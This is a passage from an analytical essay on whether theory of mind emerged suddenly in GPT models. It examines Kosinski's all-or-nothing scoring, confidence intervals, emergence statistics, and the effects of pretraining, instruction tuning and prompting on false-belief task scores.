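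The March scores imply that the four models got about 14%, 6%, 1.7% and 0.9% of the questions wrong. Each made between 30% and 50% as many errors as the one before, which is a steady improvement with no obvious break. The final scores imply less even progress, with error rates of 17% for davinci-002, 10% for davinci-003 and 1.8% for GPT-4, so errors fell by less than half and then by about four fifths. The scoring rule accounts for much of the apparent jump to GPT-4, but on these assumptions GPT-4 is still a bigger step forward than davinci-003 was.

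The assumptions are doubtful, though. The sixteen prompts are about the same people and objects, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong. If errors cluster, a model can solve more tasks with the same number of errors, and the calculation overstates how many individual prompts it got right. In the extreme case, a model answers either all sixteen prompts in a task correctly or none. The joint score then equals the average, so the rule doesn't exaggerate the jump.

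Unless we assume that a model's answers are independent of each other, a joint score only sets limits on the share of prompts the model answered correctly. That share is highest if the model made exactly one error in each task it failed, and lowest if it got all sixteen prompts wrong in those tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Prompts right, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
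| davinci-001 | 0% | anything up to about 80% | 0% | 94% |
| davinci-002 | 5% | 83% | 5% | 94% |
| davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 98% | 75% | 98% |

The ranges overlap so much that the joint scores do not prove that GPT-4 answered more prompts correctly than davinci-001. It almost certainly did, but the size of the difference is unknown.

One of Kosinski's comparisons gives a rough idea of how strongly errors cluster. On the revised stories without true-belief controls, a task had four prompts, and davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks. Adding the controls raised this to sixteen prompts, or four sets of four. If each set were as hard as the first and the answers were independent, davinci-003 would have solved 0.6^4 of the tasks, which is 13%, or about five. Kosinski reports 20%, or eight. The errors may cluster a little, or the controls may have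 been slightly easier than the false-belief stories. A difference of three tasks is too small to tell, but independence does not seem wildly wrong, at least for this model.

Kosinski's charts show only the percentage of tasks each model solved. But he put every model's responses in a public repository on the Open Science Framework, so anyone could count how many individual prompts each model answered correctly and check whether its errors fell in the same tasks.

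Joint scoring magnifies mistakes in grading as well as mistakes by the model. If one correct answer in a hundred were marked wrong at random, a perfect model would get credit for only 85% of the tasks. Kosinski mentions answers that earned no credit even though they were not clearly wrong. In one example, the model predicted that a detective believes a container holds "valuable evidence", but the key allowed only "bullets" or "pills". One such vague answer was enough to lose the whole task. He thinks the models would have scored somewhat higher if he had asked them to be more specific.

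### The case for a joint score

The percentage of prompts answered correctly would have been a poor measure of theory of mind for Kosinski to report, because a model can get most of the prompts right without tracking beliefs.

A model could use either of two very simple strategies on the popcorn story. It could answer that Sam believes the label, or it could ignore Sam and name what is really in the bag.

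| Version of the story | What Sam believes | Always name the label | Always name the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sam has only read the label | chocolate | right | wrong |
| Sam has looked inside | popcorn | wrong | right |
| The label correctly reads "popcorn" | popcorn | right | right |
| A cousin has told Sam what is inside | popcorn | wrong | right |

The first strategy gets half of the belief prompts right and the second gets three quarters, in both the original and the reversed stories. Half of the sixteen prompts ask only about the facts, so a model that also answers those correctly would get 75% of all prompts right with the first strategy and 88% with the second. Neither strategy would solve a single task, even though the second scores higher than the 83% that the independence calculation gave for davinci-002.

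Kosinski points out that requiring several right answers also makes it harder to succeed by luck. A model that guessed between the two words would get a single prompt right half the time, but all sixteen right only once in 65,536 tasks, on average.

Real models do use shortcuts like these. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour, which it could simply copy, but 28% when the story mentioned two. The second score was well below the 50% expected from guessing because the model tended to answer with what was actually true. Averaging over both kinds of question would have made it look moderately competent.

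*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reuses Kosinski's tasks and adds a comprehension question about the facts to each, partly because a model might pass by always predicting that the character will make a mistake. But a model that correctly reports where the cat is can still predict every time that John will look in the other place, and only the true-belief controls would detect this.

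A joint score rules out only the strategies that fail on at least one version of the story. Pang and colleagues accept that Kosinski's controls deal with simple heuristics, but want further tests of other explanations, such as learned associations. The joint score also treats every failure alike. davinci-003 failed some controls with transparent containers, and Kosinski suggests that it may not have understood what "transparent" means. Such a model could fail the task even if it tracked beliefs well. If it then learned the word, its joint score might rise with no change in its theory of mind.

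All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences, which can be useful when models are already very good. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. That wider spread matters to someone who wants to rely on a model, but the same magnification is misleading when the question is whether an ability appeared suddenly.

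Kosinski's rule made the test more valid but exaggerated how abruptly performance improved. A plain average has the opposite fault. It can make a real jump look gradual, so a smooth rise in the average doesn't prove that the ability grew smoothly. Suppose one model always names the contents of the bag, and its successor tracks Sam's beliefs perfectly. Their averages over all sixteen prompts would be 88% and 100%, which looks like modest progress, even though on the false-belief story the first model would always give the wrong belief and the second would always give the right one.

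### Measures that avoid the trade

The simplest improvement is to report average accuracy separately for each version of the story. A model that always names the contents would get 0% on the belief question in the false-belief story and 100% in each control. A model that always names the label would get 100% when Sam has only read the label and 0% when she has also looked inside. Separate scores make both patterns easy to recognise, and a model doesn't lose credit for one version because it failed another. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) varies its stories in this way. In each of twelve scenarios, one character moves an object while the main character is either present or absent, so the same question has a true-belief and a false-belief form.

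Accuracy still has a threshold, because it ignores how strongly the model preferred the right word. Log-odds measure the strength of that preference. They are also better than raw probabilities for judging how sudden a change is, because a steady rise in log-odds from −3 to 3 moves the probability of the right word from 5% to 95% along an S-shaped curve, with most of the change in the middle.

By themselves, log-odds are no protection against shortcuts, since a model that always names the label will strongly prefer the right word in the false-belief story. The solution is to compare two versions of the same story:

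D = ln(P(label) / P(contents)) in the false-belief story − ln(P(label) / P(contents)) in the control

The control should keep the label and the contents the same and change only Sam's knowledge, for example by having her look inside the bag. Both halves of the formula will then be large and positive for a model that always prefers the label, and large and negative for one that always prefers the contents. Either way, the two halves cancel and D is close to zero. D is well above zero only if the model's answer depends on what Sam has been able to find out.

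The cat story works the same way, with the basket and the box in place of the label and the contents. In the final manuscript, Kosinski reports that when John was away during the move, GPT-4 gave the basket a probability of 99.4% and the box 0.6%, a log-odds of 5.1 in favour of the basket. When John watched the move, the basket got 0% to one decimal place, so the log-odds were below −7. D is therefore more than 12 for this story. Averaging D over all forty stories for each GPT-3 model would be a much better test for a jump than counting the tasks solved.

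A positive D could have a simpler explanation than belief tracking. In the control where Mark phones John, the story mentions the box one more time, and that alone might make "box" more likely. The best pairs of stories therefore differ in as few words as possible. Publishing D for each story would also help, because an average could hide the fact that a model tracks beliefs well in half of the stories and not at all in the rest. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and measures how sensitive each one is to what a character knows.

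With such a measure, researchers could test the scoring explanation. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a way to do this. Researchers score the same models with both the original metric and a continuous one. They then fit a curve to the continuous scores from before the apparent jump and use it to predict where the original score should rise. If the prediction is right, the metric explains the jump. For Kosinski's results, researchers would fit the curve to models that solved almost no tasks and check whether it predicts the 20% and 75% that later models scored.

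## What eleven models and forty tasks can show

Kosinski's results contain too few data points for a fit like that. In the final version of the study, seven of the eleven models solved none of the forty tasks. If theory of mind arrived in a jump, we would want to know roughly where in the series it happened.

### Where the jump was

The largest gain between neighbouring models has moved twice. In the first scores Kosinski reported, in February 2023, it was between davinci-001 and davinci-002. A month later, it was the rise to davinci-001, from almost nothing to 40%. In August, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported a rise of 55 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which has remained the largest gain since.

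The point at which the ability appears to emerge shifted between February and March because of only about four extra tasks for davinci-001. Rewriting the stories and adding true-belief controls later shifted it again. This last placement has the best support because the controls detect shortcuts that the early stories missed.

However, two scores cannot establish how abruptly performance rose between them. A straight line, a gentle S-curve and a vertical step can all pass through GPT-3.5's final 20% and GPT-4's 75%. Distinguishing these would require scores from models in between, and Kosinski had none. A fuller series would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If neighbouring models differ tenfold in size, a rise from one to the next might be instantaneous or spread across the whole tenfold range. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one of three causes of apparent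 emergence, along with the choice of metric and tests too short to detect weak performance.

It is also unclear what to put on the horizontal axis. Kosinski's charts give each model's release date and number of parameters, but neither works well as that axis.

A graph of scores against release date would show a nearly vertical rise in March 2023, when ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and the first public GPT-4 both came out, but nobody thinks the ability grew during that month. BLOOM did worse than davinci-002 in every version that tested both, even though it came out six months later.

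Size is closer to what people mean by scale, but OpenAI did not publish it for all of these models, so Kosinski used estimates that L. Gao posted on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. By those estimates, davinci-001, davinci-002, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo all have 175 billion parameters, and BLOOM has 176 billion. A graph of score against size would show these five models in a single column, at 0%, 5%, 20%, 20% and 0% respectively. GPT-4 would have no definite place on the graph because Kosinski lists its size as unknown.

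*Making sense of transformer success* nevertheless gives GPT-4 over a trillion parameters. Its threshold of 100 billion is also more exact than the data can support, because Kosinski tested no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### How far chance could move the scores

Kosinski's forty stories are a sample of the many similar ones his assistants could have written, and every model might have scored a little differently on another forty. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. If researchers repeated the procedure many times with fresh stories, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. A standard formula (Wilson's) gives the following ranges for these scores.

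| Model | Tasks solved out of 40 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven lowest | 0 | 0% | 0 to 9% |
| davinci-002 | 2 | 5% | 1 to 17% |
| davinci-003, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 20% | 10 to 35% |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 75% | 60 to 86% |

GPT-4's lead is too large to be explained by sampling error. The same method puts its advantage over davinci-003 between 34 and 69 points. The smaller steps are much less certain. If davinci-002 and davinci-003 were equally good, a difference of six tasks or more would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. So there is also little evidence for the "gradual improvement" among these models that Kosinski uses to connect theory of mind with language skill.

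The test statistics in Kosinski's manuscript make the scores look more precise than this. They can be reproduced only by assuming 80 results per model, twice the number of tasks. Perhaps he counted each story and its reversed version separately. He reports that GPT-4 did significantly better on contents tasks (90%) than on transfer tasks (60%), with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two types were equally hard. Counting only the twenty tasks of each type gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most psychologists would not call significant.

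He also found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two types of task, and took it as a sign that both depend on a single ability. But seven of the eleven models scored zero on both types, and GPT-4 scored far above the other models on both. Almost any two skills that GPT-4 has and the older models lack would give a correlation close to 1.

Those seven zeros are an example of a floor effect, which occurs when a test is too hard to separate the weakest performers. The models that scored zero range from GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, to BLOOM, which is 1,500 times larger. With forty tasks, the smallest possible score above zero is 2.5%, and a model with a 5% chance of solving each task would still score zero 13% of the time.

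The March 2023 results suggest that there are real differences among the models that share the lowest score in the final results. On the easier March tasks, davinci-001 and BLOOM each solved about 40%, while the smaller models solved almost none. Some of those successes probably came from shortcuts that would fail the controls, but the large models were still doing something that the small ones weren't.

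### A statistic for suddenness

The creators of BIG-Bench devised a statistic for picking out sudden improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues call it the emergence score, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives it under its original name, "breakthroughness". Sort the models by scale and call their results y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

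The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result. The top of the fraction is the total rise, and the bottom is a typical step from one model to the next. Eleven models whose results rose from 0% to 75% in equal steps of 7.5 points would score 75/7.5 = 10. If most steps were tiny and one or two accounted for nearly all the rise, the score would be much higher.

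In the abstract of the published study, Kosinski gives eight models at 0%, followed by 20%, 20% and 75%. The ten steps between successive models are seven zeros, then 20, 0 and 55 percentage points. Eight of the ten are zero, so the median step is zero and the score is undefined. The score is still undefined if we use the 5% that davinci-002 gets in the body of the manuscript, because seven of the ten steps remain zero.

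How sudden the jump looks depends mainly on how many failing models we include and whether any of them got lucky, so the division by zero doesn't show infinite suddenness. If every other model among the eight lowest had solved one task by luck, the typical step would be 2.5 points and the emergence score would be 30. If we keep only the five most recent GPT models, with scores of 0%, 5%, 20%, 20% and 75%, the emergence score is 6.7. That is only mildly sudden, since five equally spaced results would give 4.

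BIG-Bench has a companion statistic called linearity, which uses the mean of the squared steps instead of their median. Linearity can be computed for Kosinski's series and is about 4.1. A perfectly even rise over eleven models would score 10 and a single leap would score 3.2, so the series looks much more like a leap.

Both formulas, though, use the models' sizes only to put them in order. The 26-fold gap below davinci-001 counts as one step, and so does the gap between two models of the same estimated size. A smooth curve can therefore get a high emergence score if most of the models come from its flat part and only one or two from further up. The order itself is also partly guesswork, because five models are tied on size and GPT-4's size is unknown.

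Either statistic would be informative only if the models had known, roughly evenly spaced sizes and several of them fell on the rising part of the curve. The test would also have to be long enough that chance differences in score were smaller than the typical step from one model to the next. Even then, Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high emergence score only as a hint.

### The same passages, 41 more models

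A different set of stories gives a better view of the weaker models. In 2022, before Kosinski posted his first version, Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote twelve unexpected-transfer scenarios for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*. In one, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while Sean watches or while he is out of the room. The passage ends with an explicit cue ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or an implicit one ("Sean goes to get the book from the").

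Each scenario has sixteen versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in whether Sean sees the move, which cue follows, which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. Every passage mentions each place twice. A model that always names the box, or always names the last place mentioned, will therefore get exactly half of the passages right.

Trott and colleagues tested one model, davinci-002. They measured its log-odds for the object's old location against the new one, and counted an answer as correct if the right location had the higher probability. Davinci-002 got 74.5% of the passages right, and its log-odds shifted in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the object move. The same model solved at most two of Kosinski's final forty tasks. The two studies used different stories, but Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring alone could produce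 a gap that large.

For comparison, 1,156 people recruited online each read one passage and filled in the missing word. The 613 who passed the language and attention checks were right 82.7% of the time. When Trott and colleagues included everyone who named one of the two places, even those who had failed the attention checks, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below davinci-002's. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of what an attentive reader can do, but it depends on excluding nearly half of the participants.

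In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and a partly new team gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The largest had about 32 billion parameters. For each model, they tested whether a character's knowledge affected the log-odds after controlling for the wording of the cue and the order in which the places appeared.

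Of the 41 models, 14 (34%) were sensitive to whether the character had missed the move, always in the right direction. "Sensitive" here means that the effect was statistically significant. The other 27 did not necessarily lack the ability, because a weak effect can easily fail the significance test, which the team had made stricter because it was testing so many models. When the team analysed all 41 models together, the log-odds for the old location were on average 1.5 higher if the character had missed the move. This is nearly the same measure as D in the previous section, where GPT-4 scored more than 12 on the single story about John's cat.

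Accuracy averaged 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. This matched davinci-002, which is estimated to have more than ten times as many parameters.

### Whether the trend is gradual

The team then fitted a regression to predict a model's accuracy from its number of parameters, the number of tokens in its training text, and whether its developers had trained it to follow instructions. Together these accounted for 44% of the variation between models (R² = 0.44). Only the number of parameters had a significant effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 12.

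At that rate, a model would have to grow more than a thousandfold to go from guessing to 75%. Larger models also matched people's answers more closely from passage to passage. These results look much more like gradual improvement than a sudden jump. They are also strong evidence against a threshold at 100 billion parameters, because models a third of that size or smaller were already sensitive to what characters know.

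But the regression assumes a straight line, so it would have shown a gradual trend even if there had been a jump. If models were spread evenly over a range of sizes (on a logarithmic scale), and all those in the lower half scored 50% and all those in the upper half 75%, a straight line through their results would slope upwards with an R² of 0.75, a better fit than the line through the real data. To distinguish a jump from a gradual trend, the team would have to fit a step or a bent line to the same 41 results and see whether it fits better. The results also vary too much to tell by looking at them. For instance, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters did better than OLMo 2 with 32 billion.

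A separate analysis covers seven larger models, most of them with 70 billion parameters or slightly more. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, compared with about a third of the smaller models. But their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the best 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, which scored 74.5%. The gap between the top two scores is only two passages, but the trend predicts a gain of about 6 points from 13 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy may level off in this range, or OLMo 2 may just be unusually good for its size.

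The lack of a significant effect from the amount of training text or instruction tuning is weak evidence that they don't matter. Models from the same family share much of their training and behave alike, so 41 models from five families provide less information than 41 unrelated ones would. The effect of more text is also hard to separate from the effect of belonging to a particular family. Giving the instruction-tuned models a direct question instead of an unfinished sentence raised their average accuracy from 59.4% to 62%, but didn't help the best ones.

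As models grow, they get better at tracking beliefs, but they also pick up habits of wording, some of which lower their scores on the test. Kosinski suspected that the explicit cue gives the answer away, and he was right about both models and people. Both named the old location more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks", and the size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it leads to wrong answers whenever John has seen the move.

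The most important limit is that the sample does not include GPT-4. The team left out the leading closed models because outsiders can't check how developers trained them. That is a good reason, but the trend therefore covers only models in the range where Kosinski's scores are low. GPT-4 might lie on an extension of the same line or far above it. Comparing finished models also can't show how the ability develops within one model. Researchers need checkpoints saved during training for that, and even two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can end up with different abilities.

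## What changed between the GPT models besides size

On Kosinski's original stories, davinci-001 solved 40% of the tasks, davinci-002 70% and davinci-003 90%. Outsiders estimate that all three models have 175 billion parameters. If that is right, size doesn't explain the gains. Kosinski attributes them to improving language skill, the third premise of his argument. But OpenAI changed several things from one model to the next, and some of those changes could have raised the scores without improving language skill.

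### The GPT family

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the models are related, citing OpenAI's index. The family starts with davinci, the largest GPT-3 model of 2020. It is a base model, meaning that OpenAI only pretrained it.

OpenAI then trained davinci further on examples of good answers, which produced text-davinci-001. Some of the examples were written by people, and the rest were written by models and rated 7 out of 7 by people. Separately, OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on computer code. By 2022 this work had led to code-davinci-002, a new base model whose training data included ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code.

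OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by giving code-davinci-002 the same kind of tuning as text-davinci-001. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Kosinski calls ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, is a further version optimised for conversation. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training data.

Some of these differences are hard to see from Kosinski's labels. He dates davinci-001 to May 2020, when OpenAI published the base model, but the first version of his paper gives the full name as text-davinci-001, a tuned model that came later. He most likely tested the tuned model and gave it the base model's date. If so, his series contains no untuned version of the largest GPT-3 model. He also lists davinci-002 under GPT-3, although it is built on code-davinci-002 and belongs to the next generation. It is also unclear which version of BLOOM he tested, because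 it is labeled BLOOMz in one chart in the later manuscript, the name of a version tuned to follow instructions.

Model names could also confuse anyone trying to repeat the study. Kosinski's davinci-002 is text-davinci-002, but OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes a different model, a base model without instruction training that OpenAI made to replace the original GPT-3 base models.

| Step | Size | Pretraining | Post-training | Tasks solved, March 2023 | Tasks solved, final version |
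|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci to text-davinci-001 | same | same | tuning on demonstrations and top-rated answers | base model not tested; then 40% | base model not tested; then 0% |
| text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 | same, by estimate | new base model, with code; other changes unpublished | same method, possibly different examples | 40% to 70% | 0% to 0% or 5% |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | same, by estimate | no known change | reinforcement learning added | 70% to 90% | 0% or 5% to 20% |
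| text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5-turbo | same by one estimate, possibly smaller | no known change | further tuning for conversation | GPT-3.5-turbo not tested | 20% to 20% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 | unpublished | unpublished | few details published | GPT-4 95% | 20% to 75% |

### What the steps say about language skill

The gain from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 supports Kosinski the most. Both models had the same kind of tuning, so the new base model is the most likely cause, although OpenAI may also have used more or better tuning examples. Much of this gain disappears in the final version of the study, where text-davinci-002 solves at most two of the forty tasks.

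The next gain is harder for him to explain. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, text-davinci-003 differs from text-davinci-002 only in post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer rather than accurate prediction of text. If this training raised the score on false-belief tasks, this part of the rise did not come from better language prediction.

The step to GPT-4 is the largest in the final results but the least informative about causes, because almost everything about the model could have changed at once.

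Davinci and code-davinci-002 are base models, and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 are tuned models built on them. Of these four, Kosinski tested only the two tuned models, so his results don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of tuning. If he had tested all four on the same stories, the difference between the two base models would have shown the effect of the new pretraining, and the difference between each base model and its tuned version would have shown the effect of tuning.

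Ye and colleagues measured some language skills that Kosinski's study did not. They tested six GPT models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of task, such as reading comprehension and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Text-davinci-001 was the weakest of the tuned models on most tasks, which fits the first gain. But text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and worse at judging sentiment and whether two sentences mean the same thing. On one set of laptop reviews, where the models had to say how the reviewer felt about a particular feature, all four tuned models scored between 84% and 86%.

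Scores on Kosinski's tasks rose from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, while scores on ordinary tests of language understanding stayed about the same. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because following a short story about two people and a cat may depend on skills that the 21 datasets hardly test.

### Acquiring an ability or bringing it out

Training can raise a model's score by giving it a new ability or by getting it to use one it already had. Researchers call the latter elicitation. To tell them apart, you can look for a prompt that makes the earlier model do as well as the later one. If there is one, the later training only brought the ability out. If you find none, the earlier model may lack the ability, or you may have missed the right prompt. In intermediate cases, the earlier model has a weak ability and training strengthens it.

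When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts to the base model davinci, the share of usable replies fell sharply on most datasets, in some cases almost to zero. With three worked examples in the prompt, davinci produced usable replies on some tasks where it had previously produced none. The model's parameters did not change, so these differences came entirely from the prompt.

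In an essay from December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities to their sources. According to *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, they suspected that training on code had given the models new abilities, probably including complex reasoning, while instruction tuning mainly unlocked abilities the models already had. Training on code might also help with false-belief tasks, since following a program requires tracking what each variable holds and which parts of the program can access a new value. But this is a guess, and code-davinci-002 may have differed from davinci in many other ways.

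Kosinski's method depends less on a model's ability to follow instructions than asking it questions would. A base model that can't follow an instruction can still complete "he will look for the cat in the". In the final version, however, he began the stories with the instruction "Complete the following story", which helps a model more if it has learned to follow instructions.

His scoring also favors predictable wording, because one unexpected first word, such as "delicious" before "popcorn", can make a model fail a whole task. A model that tracked every belief correctly but made such slips in 5% of its responses would solve only 44% of the tasks, if the slips were independent. If tuning cut the slips to 1%, the model would solve 85% without tracking beliefs any better.

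### Base models against tuned ones

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared four base models and seven tuned ones with children. The base models were Falcon (7 billion parameters), LLaMA (30 billion), davinci and BLOOM. The tuned models included text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The 37 children aged seven or eight took the Sally–Anne test and a test of non-literal language, and the 36 aged nine or ten took a third test.

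The Sally–Anne test had a standard version and a second-order version, which tests whether the child or model can work out what Sally thinks Anne believes. A correct answer earned one point, and a good explanation earned up to two more. The language test, Strange Stories, covers uses of language such as white lies, sarcasm and jokes. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The child or model must say whether she is telling the truth and why she says it. The third test has true-or-false questions about longer stories, some about facts and some about what one character thinks another believes.

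No base model reached the children's average score across all the tests. Several large tuned models did, and GPT-4 scored well above the rest. These averages look like strong evidence that tuning matters, but the results on individual tests are less clear.

On the ordinary Sally–Anne test, the closest to Kosinski's transfer tasks, the base models davinci, BLOOM and LLaMA all beat the children. Text-davinci-003 scored poorly, although it had done well on Kosinski's original stories. Van Duijn and colleagues suspect it did worse because they asked it open questions, whereas Kosinski had it finish sentences. They let the base models finish sentences, and also gave them the correct answer before asking for an explanation, because their answers often went off topic. The children and the tuned models had to explain their own answers, right or wrong. The children's average was also low for their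 age, at 45%, probably because they had to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations.

On the third test, the base models scored below the children both on questions about beliefs and on questions that only required remembering facts. This is a reason to doubt that their weakness has much to do with reasoning about minds. Van Duijn and colleagues think the long prompts may have been part of the problem.

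The groups also differed in many ways besides tuning. GPT-4 and Google's two PaLM 2 models had no untuned counterparts in the study. Only the small Falcon model was closely matched with a tuned version, which failed every second-order Sally–Anne question. Across the 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested, instruction tuning had no significant effect. So van Duijn and colleagues show that large tuned models did best in 2023, but not how much of their lead came from tuning.

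Some researchers argue that models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches them to apply what they have learned. The base models' good results on the ordinary Sally–Anne test fit this view better than the idea that tuning created the ability.

### What a better prompt can do

Tuning changes a model's parameters, so a gain after tuning might be new learning. A better prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so a gain from prompting is stronger evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023), Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey tested how different prompts affected four GPT models. They used sixteen short stories that neuroscientists had written to find the brain areas involved in theory of mind. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows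 the shoes and later leaves them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under her dress.

Each model answered every question twenty times. In the simplest condition, the prompt contained only the story and the question. In the others, it also included an instruction to think step by step, two worked examples with the reasoning written out, or both.

| Model | Plain question | Both kinds of help |
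|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | about 68% | no improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | about 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 100% |

People scored 87%, but they had only 18 seconds to read each story and then answered from memory.

With plain questions, the scores rise by 29 points from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, which could look like a sudden advance. With help, the gap is 9 points, and the scores rise in even steps from text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. The steps might be less even on a harder test, since GPT-4 could not have scored above 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo scored low with plain questions mainly because it often replied that the story did not give enough information, which Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey usually counted as wrong. Such replies probably explain less of the gap in Kosinski's results, because sentence completions leave less room for them.

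The worked examples might have taught the models a trick, since in both of them a character misses an event and so doesn't know about it. To check, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey retested text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 on the stories each had got wrong, using examples that had nothing to do with beliefs. These examples, which concerned the consequences of an event or described scenes without people, also raised the scores. The models therefore didn't need examples about false belief to improve, though this check used only six stories for text-davinci-003 and four for GPT-4.

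The whole experiment is small too, with only sixteen questions. Repeating each question twenty times measures how consistently a model answers it, but doesn't make the set of questions any larger. The 41-point gain for GPT-3.5-turbo equals more than six questions, but the 5-point lead of text-davinci-002 over text-davinci-003 equals less than one, so it hardly contradicts Kosinski's ranking.

Written reasoning may also let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, rather than only bring out a hidden ability. A model that writes "Sarah doesn't know that her sister borrowed her shoes" can use that sentence when it chooses the answer, and it might be unable to work out the same thing in a single step. Its parameters must already contain what it needs to write the sentence, but that doesn't mean it could have solved the problem without writing anything.

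Text-davinci-002 was the only model trained without reinforcement learning and the only one that didn't benefit from the prompts. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that reinforcement learning may be what lets models use such help. This is only a possibility, because the comparison includes just one model without reinforcement learning. Some developers release the same open model before and after tuning, which allows a much cleaner test.

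### Whether anyone taught the models

If most of the ability came from pretraining, its source could be ordinary writing about people, psychologists' own tests, or both. Kosinski expects ordinary writing to be enough. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that books and online forums are full of irony, jokes and misunderstandings. They suggest that this is why the large tuned models did so well on Strange Stories, including completely new ones. Sally–Anne problems depend more on reasoning about who is where and what they can see, a kind of reasoning that appears less in the text the models learn from.

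The models' training data probably included the classic tests as well. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's data likely included published collections of theory-of-mind tasks, so a high score on those might reflect memory of the wording. To avoid this, Kosinski used the new stories from August 2021 and models trained on data from before September 2021.

The dates make it very unlikely that the models memorised the stories during pretraining, but they don't rule out exposure during post-training. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it could have collected demonstrations and ratings until shortly before each release. The stories were also online from February 2023. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* warns that closed models are prone to "training away", in which developers keep updating a model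 with new test items, so that it looks more sophisticated although its underlying computations have not changed.

I doubt that this explains GPT-4's results.

In mid-March 2023, GPT-4 solved 95% of the original stories, which had gone online only weeks earlier. It solved 75% of the final battery, which added rewritten stories and true-belief controls. The final tests also used a newer version of GPT-4, from June, so part of the drop may reflect changes in the model rather than in the tasks.

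A model may have learned the general pattern of such stories even if the wording is new. Van Duijn and colleagues tested for this by giving the models each Sally–Anne story in its original form, with new names and objects, and as a completely new scenario with the same kind of false belief. They compare Kosinski's stories to the second of these. Even GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did worse as the stories moved further from the original, and both fell well below the children on completely new second-order stories. Some of their success on the other versions may therefore have come from familiarity with the stories.

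Kosinski replies that a model with a memorised solution would still need something like theory of mind to adapt it to the reversed stories and the true-belief controls. This answers the charge of copying well, but it is less effective against a learned rule such as "people look where they last saw the object unless someone tells them otherwise", which could let a model pass many of the controls in the transfer tasks. Whether using that rule would count as tracking beliefs is a question about the fourth premise, but learning it from stories would be what Kosinski predicts.

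Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey had a different reason to think that memory mattered little in their study. Their belief stories and their control stories about photographs and maps came from the same publications, so a model that relied on memory should have done about equally well on both. But control scores rose steadily from the oldest model to the newest, while belief scores did not.

Deliberate training is the hardest possibility to exclude. Kosinski argues that nothing indicates anyone built the ability in, and that no research shows scientists knew how to. The lack of any indication is limited evidence when a model's developer keeps the training data secret. Ye and colleagues note that including a type of task in tuning may greatly improve performance on it, and that OpenAI doesn't say in its documentation which tasks it included.

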